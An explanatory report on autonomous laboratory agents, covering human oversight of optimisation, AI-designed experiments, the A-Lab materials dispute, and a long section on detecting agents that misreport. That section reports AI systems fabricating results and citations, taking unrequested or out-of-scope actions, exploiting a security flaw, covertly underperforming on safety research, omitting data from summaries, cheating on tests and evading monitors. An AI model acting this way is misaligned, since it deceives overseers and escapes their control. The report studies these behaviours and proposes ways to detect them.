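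Here people contribute mainly before the experiment, by writing down what they know about each procedure and how to interpret its results. The central agent turns a procedure into a list of steps, with a rule for what to do after each possible outcome. People can therefore read the list beforehand and require approval at one risky step without watching the others.

Calibration also suits this approach because success is easy to define, a failed attempt wastes little, and the agents can try again. A search for a new material has none of these advantages, so the Oxford result is weak evidence that agents could run one with as little supervision. The agents matched experts on the final state, but that doesn't show how often they misjudged a measurement along the way.

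### When people make a campaign worse

The evidence suggests that whether more human involvement improves safety depends on what the person knows and when they act.

In the exosuit simulations, the wearer began with 90 data points and the optimiser with three. When Rodemann and colleagues gave the wearer far fewer, every human-machine team did worse than the optimiser alone, including the team with Shapley values. An explanation helps someone compare a proposal with what they know, and these wearers knew too little for that to be useful. Adachi and colleagues cite a similar result from machine learning, where researchers who tuned their models by hand did worse than a method that picked settings randomly. A survey they mention found that most AI researchers still preferred to tune by hand.

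*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026), however, summarises earlier work in which expert feedback made searches considerably more efficient, even when the feedback was incomplete or noisy. The two findings are compatible because random mistakes in an expert's advice tend to cancel out, whereas a firm belief in the wrong temperature biases every experiment in the same direction.

Scientists can also intervene when a campaign has only had bad luck. Suppose each new experiment in a healthy campaign has a 10% chance of beating the best result so far. About 35% of the time, the next ten experiments will bring no improvement. A scientist who changes the strategy after every ten experiments without an improvement will abandon many campaigns that were doing well, and if the next experiment happens to succeed, she will probably credit the change. Waiting for 20 experiments without an improvement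 cuts the chance of a false alarm to 12%, but a campaign that really is stuck then wastes ten more experiments.

How someone steps in also affects how much harm they can do. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure in which the software presents its top few candidates and the expert either picks one or rejects them all and suggests another. Picking from the list is fairly safe. In the earlier colour example, an expert who preferred mixture A to B would have given up only two points by the software's estimate. Rejecting the whole list could lose much more, but it is the only option that can rescue a campaign whose surrogate model is badly wrong.

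An expert's knowledge is most useful at the start, when the software has little data. In the microscope simulations, the software's early choices reduced uncertainty no faster than random ones, so an expert would have lost little by overruling it then. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) adopts CoExBO's idea of reducing the expert's influence over time and adds data from earlier experiments and simulations, which can also help make up for the early shortage of data. Its method also lets users switch off the expert's preferences.

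A laboratory can test whether its experts improve results when they overrule the software. For at least the first 20 such cases, the laboratory can run both the expert's choice and the experiment she rejected. If her choice does better in 15 of them, her judgment is probably helping, but if it does better in only nine, she may be more useful reviewing the objective. This comparison covers only immediate results, and an experiment that scores badly may still provide useful data for the model.

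### Designs that nobody understands

All these methods assume that a person with enough information will understand the software's plans. This may not always hold, since some AI-designed physics experiments worked before anyone could explain them.

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2016) describes Melvin, a program that arranges lasers, crystals, mirrors and other parts on a simulated table. Melvin calculates the quantum state each arrangement would produce and keeps the arrangements that meet a goal set by physicists. Later software from Krenn's group proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, without the entangled pairs and special measurement that physicists normally use. The design looked wrong to the physicists at first, but in 2024 a team led from Nanjing University built an experiment on this principle, and it worked.

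Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) applied a similar approach to much larger instruments in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. These detectors measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser beams sent along two arms, each several kilometres long. The software searched through simulated arrangements of lasers and mirrors, and the best designs could see almost four times as far as the best known human designs, and so observe up to 50 times as much of the universe. The physicists published 50 of the designs. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2025 that they needed months to understand one, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring. It appeared to use an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

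One view is that scientists don't have to understand such a design to oversee it, as long as they can test it. The same measurement shows whether the photon experiment produces entangled photons, whoever designed the apparatus. Doctors similarly used general anaesthetics safely for generations without knowing how they cause unconsciousness. On this view, requiring scientists to understand every design first would rule out the most original ideas, since these are the most likely to look wrong. Scientists would still need to understand the hazards, such as the power of the laser, but they can do that without knowing why the design works.

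The opposing view is that a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. The evolved circuits that picked up radio signals passed their test, and so did the oscillators that stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron. An engineer who had understood the circuits would have predicted both failures. Understanding also helps expose a wrong objective, because a person who knows how a design gets its high score can ask whether the method is legitimate. And it lets people use an idea elsewhere, whereas a design that has only passed a test is known to work only for the purpose it was tested for.

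The disagreement is partly about cost. Physicists can test a tabletop experiment quickly, vary the conditions, repeat the measurement and work out the explanation later. A new gravitational-wave detector would be too expensive for anyone to build several and keep the best. The only affordable test of the complete design is a simulation, and the software has already used that simulation to search for high-scoring designs. If the simulation leaves out a source of noise, the winning design may be the one that benefits most from the omission. Running the same simulation again would not reveal this, but a physicist who understood what the extra ring was for could work out which kinds of noise would disrupt it and check whether the simulation included them.

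## Detecting an agent that departs from its instructions or misreports

Scientists need an accurate account of what the laboratory did, whether they judge an experiment by understanding it or by testing it. When a language-model agent runs the equipment, it often writes that account too. The agent may have taken steps that nobody requested or skipped requested ones, and it may not report either.

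### Four explanations for one reading

Suppose a scientist asks an agent to measure the strength of 20 samples. The agent returns 20 readings, including 52 for sample 14, but the instrument never saved a file under that sample's name. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened to sample 14 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent's code copied the reading for sample 13 into two rows | Sample 13 also reads 52, the code contains the fault, and similar errors lower results as often as they raise them |
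| Unrequested action | The sample broke, so the agent made and measured a replacement without asking | The command log contains steps that nobody requested, and a file with a reading of 52 exists under another name |
| Result shaped to please | The sample broke, and the agent made up a plausible number because the form required 20 | No file contains the reading, and the agent stops inventing numbers when the form accepts "no result" |
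| Deliberate concealment | The sample broke, and the agent made up a number and hid the failure | The agent received an error message before it wrote the report, then took a step that only served to hide it, such as deleting the message |

The scientist receives the same 20 readings in every case, so to tell the cases apart she has to examine the commands, the instrument files and the messages the agent received. The final output often doesn't show why an agent departed from its instructions. For example, when GPT-5 produced a faulty design that tried to override a fixed volume in the protein campaign, it could have misunderstood the rule or decided to ignore it.

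Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes two cases, published by OpenAI, that resemble the invented reading. In one, an agent could not find the earnings figures it needed, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. In the other, an agent correctly named the lakes above a certain size but could not provide the required web citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. Checking the list would not have exposed this, because only the evidence was false. In a laboratory, an agent could report a correct melting point that it remembered from the literature instead of measuring.

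Concealment is harder to prove than the other three. It counts as deliberate if the agent had the information, left it out, and did something else that kept people from finding out, whether or not the agent has intentions like a person's. Written reasoning that states a plan to hide an error is strong evidence, but the lack of a stated plan proves little, because written reasoning is often incomplete. Most known examples come from tests designed to provoke this behaviour. In scenarios built by Anthropic, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. OpenAI also found cases while training its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which left instructions for later versions of itself on hiding mistakes.

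### Sleepwalking at the microscope

The best-documented unrequested actions by an AI agent on a real instrument involve an atomic force microscope, which moves a fine tip on a flexible arm (the cantilever) across a surface to map its height and friction. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA, the Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant, which runs such a microscope. A language model reads the user's request and passes it to one of two agents. The first finds example code in the microscope's documentation, adapts it and runs it. The second improves and analyses images. An agent that gets stuck writes "NEED HELP" to hand the task to the other, and "FINAL ANSWER" ends the run.

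The researchers also wrote AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks for testing such systems. Some are as simple as withdrawing the tip from the sample. Others require the agents to capture an image with particular settings and calculate the height of its tallest point. The tasks required the microscope-control agent in 66 cases, and most of the rest used stored images. Each model tried every task three times, and researchers scored each attempt 1, 0.5 or 0 after checking the microscope's software and the log.

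| Language model | Average score | Attempts counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 29.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at most 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | at most 39.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% | 66.7% |

The limits for Claude and Llama assume that every attempt without an error earned full marks. Claude's result surprised the researchers because it had answered questions about materials better than the other models. Its most common error here was sending a task to the wrong agent, which happened in 28.3% of attempts.

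Mandal and colleagues also compared the two-agent design with a single agent that had all the tools. On ten of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 70% with two agents and 58% with one. They conclude that several agents work better, but the gap is fewer than four attempts out of 30, which could easily be chance. Each of the other models did about equally well with either design.

In one test, Mandal and colleagues asked an agent only to change the cantilever type in the software. The agent changed it, then lowered the tip to the surface and scanned an image. Lowering a tip unexpectedly can damage the tip or the sample. In another test, GPT-4o added steps to a request for an image and a friction measurement. The researchers call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agents act from memory instead of following instructions.

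Another possible explanation for the cantilever case is that the agent applied the wrong instructions. Its standing instructions included a routine for capturing images: set the parameters, approach the surface if directed to, and scan. The two extra steps it took are the second and third steps of that routine. The agent did not conceal these unrequested steps. Its final answer listed both, so anyone who read it could have caught them, though only after the tip had moved.

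It is unclear how often this happened. Mandal and colleagues report that GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 15% of its attempts, but their four error categories add up to 38.3%, more than the 29% they give as the total. If the total and the other three categories are right, the figure is 5.7%.

The researchers withheld the documentation for dangerous operations, such as laser alignment, from the agents. That would not have prevented the sleepwalking, because lowering the tip is a routine operation that most experiments require. The team considered having a person approve risky actions but decided against it because waiting would slow the experiments.

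### Newer tests of laboratory agents

All four of these models are now old. *AutoLabs* (2025) reports a later test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where agents wrote procedures for a liquid-handling robot. The researchers tried 20 versions of the system on five experiments, from preparing calibration samples to timed reactions on several plates. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model, cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. During long conversations, the models sometimes stopped following their standing instructions, so the team added a final check of every procedure.

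The best version scored 0.89 on a challenging synthesis, using a measure called F1 that compares the agent's steps with a reference procedure written by people:

F1 = 2 × matching steps / (steps in the reference + steps the agent wrote)

If the reference has 20 steps and the agent writes 22, of which 19 match, F1 is 38/42, or 0.90. This agent missed one step and added three. The score would be the same whether the extra steps stirred a vial for longer or heated a sealed vial. An agent can therefore have a high average score and still occasionally add a dangerous step.

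Evidence about current models on real equipment comes mainly from single campaigns, such as Duke's trapped-ion experiment. Newer models are more capable than GPT-4o, but one campaign cannot show how often they depart from their instructions.

### Undisclosed shortcuts in AI-written papers

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether agents that run whole research projects follow good scientific practice. The research was entirely computational. Two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, developed programs to classify strings of coloured symbols by a hidden rule, then wrote papers about the results. The task was new, so the systems could not have memorised the answers.

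The researchers looked for four problems: choosing favourable datasets, leaking test data into training, reporting only flattering measures, and selecting results after seeing their performance on the final test.

| Problem | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable datasets | Chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of selections, whatever their difficulty | Made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see earlier scores, and 18.0% when it could not |
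| Leaked test data | None found, but used partial or invented data in 2 of 20 runs | None found, but used partial or invented data in 5 of 20 runs |
| Flattering measures | Not found, but the choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions | Not found, but reported neither of the requested measures in 16 of 40 runs |
| Selection after the test | Picked the worst candidate in 10% of trials when its test score looked best, and in 1% otherwise | Did so in 49% of trials, and in 0% otherwise |

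In the last row, "worst" means the candidate with the poorest results before the final test. The researchers swapped the test scores among five candidates, and both systems largely followed the swapped scores.

Luo and colleagues detected the partial and invented data by secretly reversing 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could match only about 80% or 70% of them. Four of The AI Scientist v2's runs scored between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the datasets or used only part of them, and its papers did not always disclose this. One of Agent Laboratory's two altered runs scored 71%, just above its limit of 70%. The other scored below the limit, so detecting it required reading the code.

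Luo and colleagues then measured how well a reviewer, itself a language model, could find the four problems. For each problem, it examined 200 projects, half of which had that problem. Leaked data and flattering measures were too rare in the real projects, so the researchers planted examples of both. The reviewer was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

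The improvement is large enough to justify keeping these records and giving them to reviewers. But even with the records, the reviewer wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a problem, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. The experiment did not include human reviewers, who might do better or worse.

### Frontier models in 2026

More recent evidence concerns much stronger models, but none of it comes from a physical laboratory. In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on AI safety research. The model abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after a switch to another model.

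OpenAI published its investigation that November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes the main experiment, which paired programming tasks with the same technical content. Names, comments and documentation presented one task in each pair as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

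Open refusals explain little of the gap, which fell from 6 percentage points to 5 without them. Excluding runs in which Astra's written reasoning stated a plan to hold back reduced it only to 4.7. When OpenAI also excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. A monitor that looks for admissions of holding back would therefore have missed nearly all of the lost work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it in the original sessions too, according to passages from the company's report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

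OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a longer plan, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. But in some cases Astra clearly concealed what it had done. When asked to export data that included another model's reasoning, for example, it left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

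Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, mostly describes unrequested actions. In one case, the model Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online tool for scientific analysis, then found a security flaw and used the university's server to finish the calculation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form several times despite instructions to stop before the final step. It had expected another confirmation page, so this looks like a mistake.

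Haiku also sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was probably writing example content for a practice task on randomly chosen web pages, though from outside the tip looked like an attempt to deceive the police. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip 72 days after it was sent. A laboratory running 100 experiments a day would have completed 7,200 in that time.

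Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new detection tools blocked all the reported cases in its tests. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the tools work, because the company already knew about those cases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of its 475 runs. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models identified their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*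 (2026). AISI does not conclude that they meant to deceive. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training matters more than ability.

UK AISI defines a system's monitorability as the extent to which people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

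A model can look better or worse than its predecessor depending on the test. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its scope far more often than Sol (Financial Express, *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*). OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less reliable at explaining what it had done (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). The GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI did release were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the safety document discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

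### What carries over to a physical laboratory

Laboratories use the same general-purpose models, or closely related ones, so some of this behaviour will probably occur there too. Many of the incidents began when an obstacle interrupted a model's work but it still had to produce a result. Such obstacles are common in laboratories, where reagent bottles run out, racks jam and samples break.

The rates are much less likely to carry over to laboratories. A cybersecurity test asks an agent to break into computers, whereas a laboratory agent may only be able to move liquids and read a spectrum. Astra's lost effort was linked to ethical doubts, which a search for battery electrolytes would rarely raise. Work with toxins or viruses might raise them often, but nobody appears to have tested this.

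Tests can also misrepresent how an agent behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how a test will judge them. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that did better in tests still tended to behave better in real use, so such tests may be more reliable for choosing between two agents than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

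Unlike a purely computational project, a physical laboratory has balances and other equipment that leave evidence the agent did not write. Reduced effort, however, is harder to recognise in a laboratory. OpenAI had a list of what a complete job should contain, but nobody knows in advance how many good catalysts a search should find, so an agent that quietly did less would look like one working on difficult chemistry.

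### Checks to run during a campaign

Staff can check an agent's reports against blind control samples, which have known values but are labelled like any other sample. Some controls should be unable to give a reading, like the empty well used to test the measurement before a campaign. An agent that returns a plausible number for one of these has either made a mistake or made up the result. Controls have to look ordinary because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Once the agent has reported, staff should mark the result as a control so that it does not influence later choices.

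A laboratory needs more controls to detect rarer misreporting. If an agent would misreport 10% of such samples, 29 controls give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it would misreport 2%, the laboratory needs 149 for the same chance. Thirty correct reports in a row are therefore good evidence that the agent does not misreport frequently, but it may still do so occasionally.

A separate program can compare every reported result with the raw instrument files, since this requires no extra experiments. As with the decision record, the agent must not be able to change these files. The program recalculates each reported number and checks that the agent used all the data. If a report gives the average of 48 wells and the file contains 60, someone needs to find out what happened to the other 12. These checks would catch the partial datasets that Luo and colleagues found, as well as the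 invented strength reading for sample 14. They would not catch a real measurement of the wrong sample, because detecting that requires a barcode or a camera. Asking the agent whether it left anything out is a poor substitute, given how AISI's models answered such questions.

A laboratory can also repeat a task under a different description, as OpenAI did. For example, it could describe the same assay once as a safety test of a new solvent and once as a performance test, then compare how many of the necessary steps the agent completes. Often the agent only needs to plan the experiment, not run it, which saves reagents. Both descriptions must be true, and neither should hide a hazard, because an agent that openly declines dangerous work is doing what it should. The laboratory could also shuffle the options in the instructions, since Agent Laboratory usually took the first four.

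This method needs many more steps to detect a small effect than a large one. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% of steps completed to 60% requires about 30 independent steps under each description. For a gap like Astra's, between 16% and 10%, the same chance requires nearly 500. Steps within one task tend to succeed or fail together, so a real test would need more.

Finally, software can compare the planned steps with the steps the equipment carried out. In the cantilever case, the plan had one step and the microscope performed three. A safety gate like Duke's could have let the two extra steps through, because lowering the tip and scanning are allowed operations with permitted settings. To catch them, the gate would also need a list of the operations the task requires. Stating the scope clearly also helps. In AISI's simulations, Astra's out-of-scope attacks fell substantially once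 it was told that anything not listed was out of scope.

People should rank the differences by their possible consequences rather than rely on an overall score such as F1. An extra minute of stirring may need only a note in the record, whereas an unplanned heating step should stop the run. The software should also identify each chemical by a unique code, because a comparison that tolerates small differences in spelling, as the AutoLabs one did, could confuse "methanol" with "ethanol". Software can block an extra step, but it may not recognise a missing one until the run is over, so it should repeat the comparison after the run, before adding the result to the campaign's data.

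## Checking a result before believing it

A laboratory's report can match its instrument files exactly and still be wrong, because the same data can support more than one conclusion. The best-known example is A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley. People disagree about what its powders were, though nobody disputes that its robots mixed and heated them or that its instruments recorded real measurements.

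### 41 compounds in 17 days

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. They later corrected the paper and changed "novel" in its title to "inorganic".

People chose the targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They kept compounds that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which lists structures known from experiments. They then removed any composition that appeared in a large collection of published recipes or in a standard handbook. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air, and the team picked those with readily available ingredients.

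For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures suggested up to five recipes, based on how chemists had made similar compounds. Another model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes. Software then estimated how much of the product was the target. If the estimate was more than 50%, the laboratory stopped working on that target. Otherwise, an algorithm used the reactions observed so far to look for a better route.

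The algorithm could be effective. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, produced either glassy samples or two simpler phosphates whose further reaction would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, which raised that energy to 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the share of the target rose to 75%.

But 50% is a low threshold for claiming a new material. Chemists normally want an almost pure sample, because otherwise they can't reliably measure its composition. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that seven of the 41 claimed products didn't reach even 50%. Excluding those seven lowers the laboratory's success rate from 71% to 59%, or 34 of 58 targets.

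The stopping rule also favours false successes over false failures. A-Lab tried about six recipes per target and stopped when one seemed to work. If the analysis wrongly reports success for 5% of failed recipes, and these errors are independent, a target that the laboratory can't make has a 26% chance of at least one false success in six attempts. A false failure usually leads to another try.

### Reading a diffraction pattern

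A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal contains evenly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays reflected from them reinforce one another only at certain angles, given by

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance over which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the X-rays and the layers. With the copper X-rays that many laboratories use (λ = 1.54 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a repeat distance of 4.2 ångströms produces a peak at 21.1°. Instruments report twice the angle θ. A crystal has many sets of layers, so it produces a pattern of many peaks, and a powder that contains several compounds produces all their patterns on top of one another.

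Rietveld refinement is the usual way to separate the overlapping diffraction patterns of compounds in a mixture. A person or program lists the compounds that may be present, and software calculates the pattern they would produce. The software then adjusts details such as the size of each crystal's repeating unit and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

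The method measures how well a given list of compounds explains the data, but a different list might do better. Leaving a compound off the list also distorts the reported amounts. Suppose a powder is 40% target, 35% a listed impurity and 25% an unlisted one. The listed compounds must add up to 100%, so the software would report 40/75, or 53%, for the target and count a failed recipe as a success.

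A-Lab automated this step with a program trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reducing the mismatch between the two patterns. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns from a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. That is a narrow range compared with A-Lab's targets, which contained 33 elements and had 40 types of structure.

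A low mismatch is also a proxy for a correct identification. Leeman and colleagues point out that one small missing peak can disprove a proposed structure while barely changing the overall mismatch. An expert would look for that peak, but a program rewarded for reducing the overall mismatch gains little reward from accounting for it.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Most of the argument about A-Lab concerns compositional disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own fixed positions. Table salt is ordered, with sodium and chlorine atoms in alternating positions. If potassium replaces some of the sodium, the potassium atoms can take sodium positions at random. Chemists call such a crystal disordered, and they can vary its composition continuously.

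Disorder is hard to calculate because the standard methods need a definite atom in every position. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered structures, whereas the ICSD contains many disordered ones. Comparing the two can make an ordered version of a well-known disordered material look like a new compound. The ordered version might really be new if someone made it, since order can change a material's magnetic or catalytic properties, but the evidence would have to show that the atoms were ordered.

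X-rays sometimes can't show which atom is where, because they scatter from electrons and atoms with similar numbers of electrons look almost the same. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so swapping them hardly changes the diffraction pattern.

### The critique

Leeman and colleagues, who work at Princeton and University College London, examined 43 products: the 41 in the headline and two that people had made by reheating failed samples. A-Lab's team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of these:

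| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to identify the product | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A disordered version was already known, and nothing showed that the product was ordered | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues think the 24 products in the third row, two thirds of the total, are probably known disordered materials. Five products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

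Leeman and colleagues accepted that three products matched the predictions, or 5% of the 58 targets. People had made one of the three by reheating it, so A-Lab made only two by itself. Other researchers had already reported all three, and Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their own analysis has a weakness. They didn't have the original measurements, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs and had to guess some of the instrument's settings. They acknowledge that other researchers could improve on their fits. This weakness matters little when a large peak is plainly missing, but more when two explanations fit about equally well.

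### One oxide, two readings

Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide, is one of the two products that people made by reheating. Both sides largely agree on what it contains, so it is easier to see where they differ.

In the predicted crystal, layers of half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers of pure magnesium. This arrangement repeats every 4.2 ångströms, so it should produce a diffraction peak at about 21.1°. If the metals were mixed at random, every layer would be about a quarter nickel, the arrangement would repeat every 2.1 ångströms, and there would be no peak at that angle. The measured diffraction pattern has no peak there.

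The size of the crystal's repeating unit gives the composition. It measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide, and it changes almost in proportion as one metal replaces the other. The structure file for A-Lab's product gives 4.2031, so the share of nickel is

(4.214 − 4.2031) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.26

The formula Mg₃NiO₄ requires 0.25. The powder therefore had the right composition, but the atoms were not in the predicted order.

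Szymanski and colleagues count this powder as a success. Their corrected paper explains that calculations can't represent disorder, so they accept a disordered version of a target if it keeps the overall composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues call the powder an ordinary mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides in a single crystal, which chemists have studied for years. They also argue that an ordered and a disordered crystal don't have the same structure, because their symmetry differs. The corrected supplement cites a 1992 study of a material with this composition.

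The evidence is less clear for MgTi₂NiO₆. The ordered and disordered versions have peaks at the same angles, and the heights differ only slightly. Leeman and colleagues could explain the pattern with a known disordered material and 2% nickel oxide. They prefer that explanation because it requires no new material, but they acknowledge that very careful measurements might show order.

### The correction

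In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ because it had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could produce similar patterns. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis.

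The success rate depends on what counts as a success and on which targets are included:

| Count | Successes | Targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| Without the compound in the training data | 40 | 57 | 70% |
| Inconclusive results counted as failures | 36 | 57 | 63% |
| Inconclusive results left out | 36 | 53 | 68% |
| Products that Leeman and colleagues accept | 3 | 58 | 5% |

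Szymanski and colleagues now report 63%, the most conservative rate from their own analysis. The share of individual recipes that worked fell further, from 37% to 30%.

Since the correction, the paper no longer claims 41 materials new to science. The explanation that readers misunderstood "new" is not entirely convincing, because the original paper also stated that, to the best of its authors' knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets.

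The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets. Counting the inconclusive results as successes, A-Lab made 36 of the 44 targets with an earlier report (82%) but only four of the 13 without one (31%). Compounds that nobody has reported may be harder to make, so a 63% success rate is probably too optimistic for a list of unknown materials. The team may also have searched the literature more thoroughly for its disputed successes than for its failures, which would exaggerate the gap.

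The four targets not previously reported are the strongest candidates for new materials, but Leeman and colleagues doubt all four. They consider the fits for three too poor to be evidence. The fourth is a calcium nickel phosphate whose predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate.

The two groups still disagree about many individual products. Szymanski and colleagues found that, for each of the 36 confirmed compounds, only explanations that included the target fit the X-ray pattern satisfactorily. But they accept disordered versions of the target and relied on the same X-ray patterns as before, so their reanalysis can't show that atoms were ordered where X-rays can't distinguish them.

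### Success, novelty and rival explanations

Three separate faults contributed to the original claim, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

The test of success was unreliable. For example, the original fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, a barium oxide, left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with a mixture of 44% barium tin oxide, 21% of a known disordered compound with the target's composition, and leftover starting materials. If they are right, the target made up far less than 50% of the product, even counting the disordered compound. Better analysis software could have caught this.

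The definition of novelty was too weak. Better software would not have fixed this, because a compound can be identified correctly and still have been reported before. Even Leeman and colleagues find the evidence for CaFe₂P₂O₉ convincing, but mineralogists described a natural mineral with this composition in 2023, after A-Lab's team had submitted its paper. The team could hardly have known about that mineral, but for many other targets the earlier reports were decades old.

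The laboratory also did too little to rule out rival explanations. Its software compared each pattern with those of known compounds, but it didn't systematically test whether known compounds alone could explain the data. For example, the original fit for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, a phosphate of potassium, titanium and chromium, missed several peaks, all of which match ordinary chromium oxide. Leeman and colleagues explained the pattern with that oxide and a known phosphate that contains no chromium, so the chromium added to the mixture may not have ended up in the target.

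### How to check a promising result

The easiest check uses data the laboratory already has. Someone lists the starting materials, likely contaminants, and known compounds that the ingredients could form, then fits the pattern with and without the target. If the fit without the target is about as good, the result is inconclusive.

It is better to compare the explanations before the experiment, because the comparison shows which measurement would tell them apart. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, a magnesium copper vanadium oxide, the clearest sign of order would have been a peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so they could not have detected it.

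The next step is to make the material again from fresh ingredients. Measuring the same powder twice tests only the instrument, whereas a new batch can also reveal a weighing error, a contaminated crucible or a mislabelled sample. The laboratory should judge the new batch by its own result alone. But a new batch probably won't expose a mistake in the analysis, because the software is likely to misread the pattern the same way again.

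An orthogonal measurement, which relies on a different physical principle, can expose such a mistake. For a new inorganic material, this could mean measuring the elements it contains. An average over the whole powder may not be enough, because a mixture of two known compounds can contain the same elements in the same proportions as the target. A microscope that maps the elements grain by grain can show whether they are in the same crystals. Neutron diffraction can help establish whether the atoms are ordered, because some atoms that scatter X-rays similarly scatter neutrons differently.

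A-Lab's team mapped the elements in one sample, from a failed attempt to make a calcium chromium phosphate. The ratio of phosphorus to metal was 0.37 instead of the expected 0.66, which supported the team's suspicion that some of the phosphorus had evaporated. A similar map of the calcium nickel phosphate could have shown whether the calcium and nickel were in the same grains.

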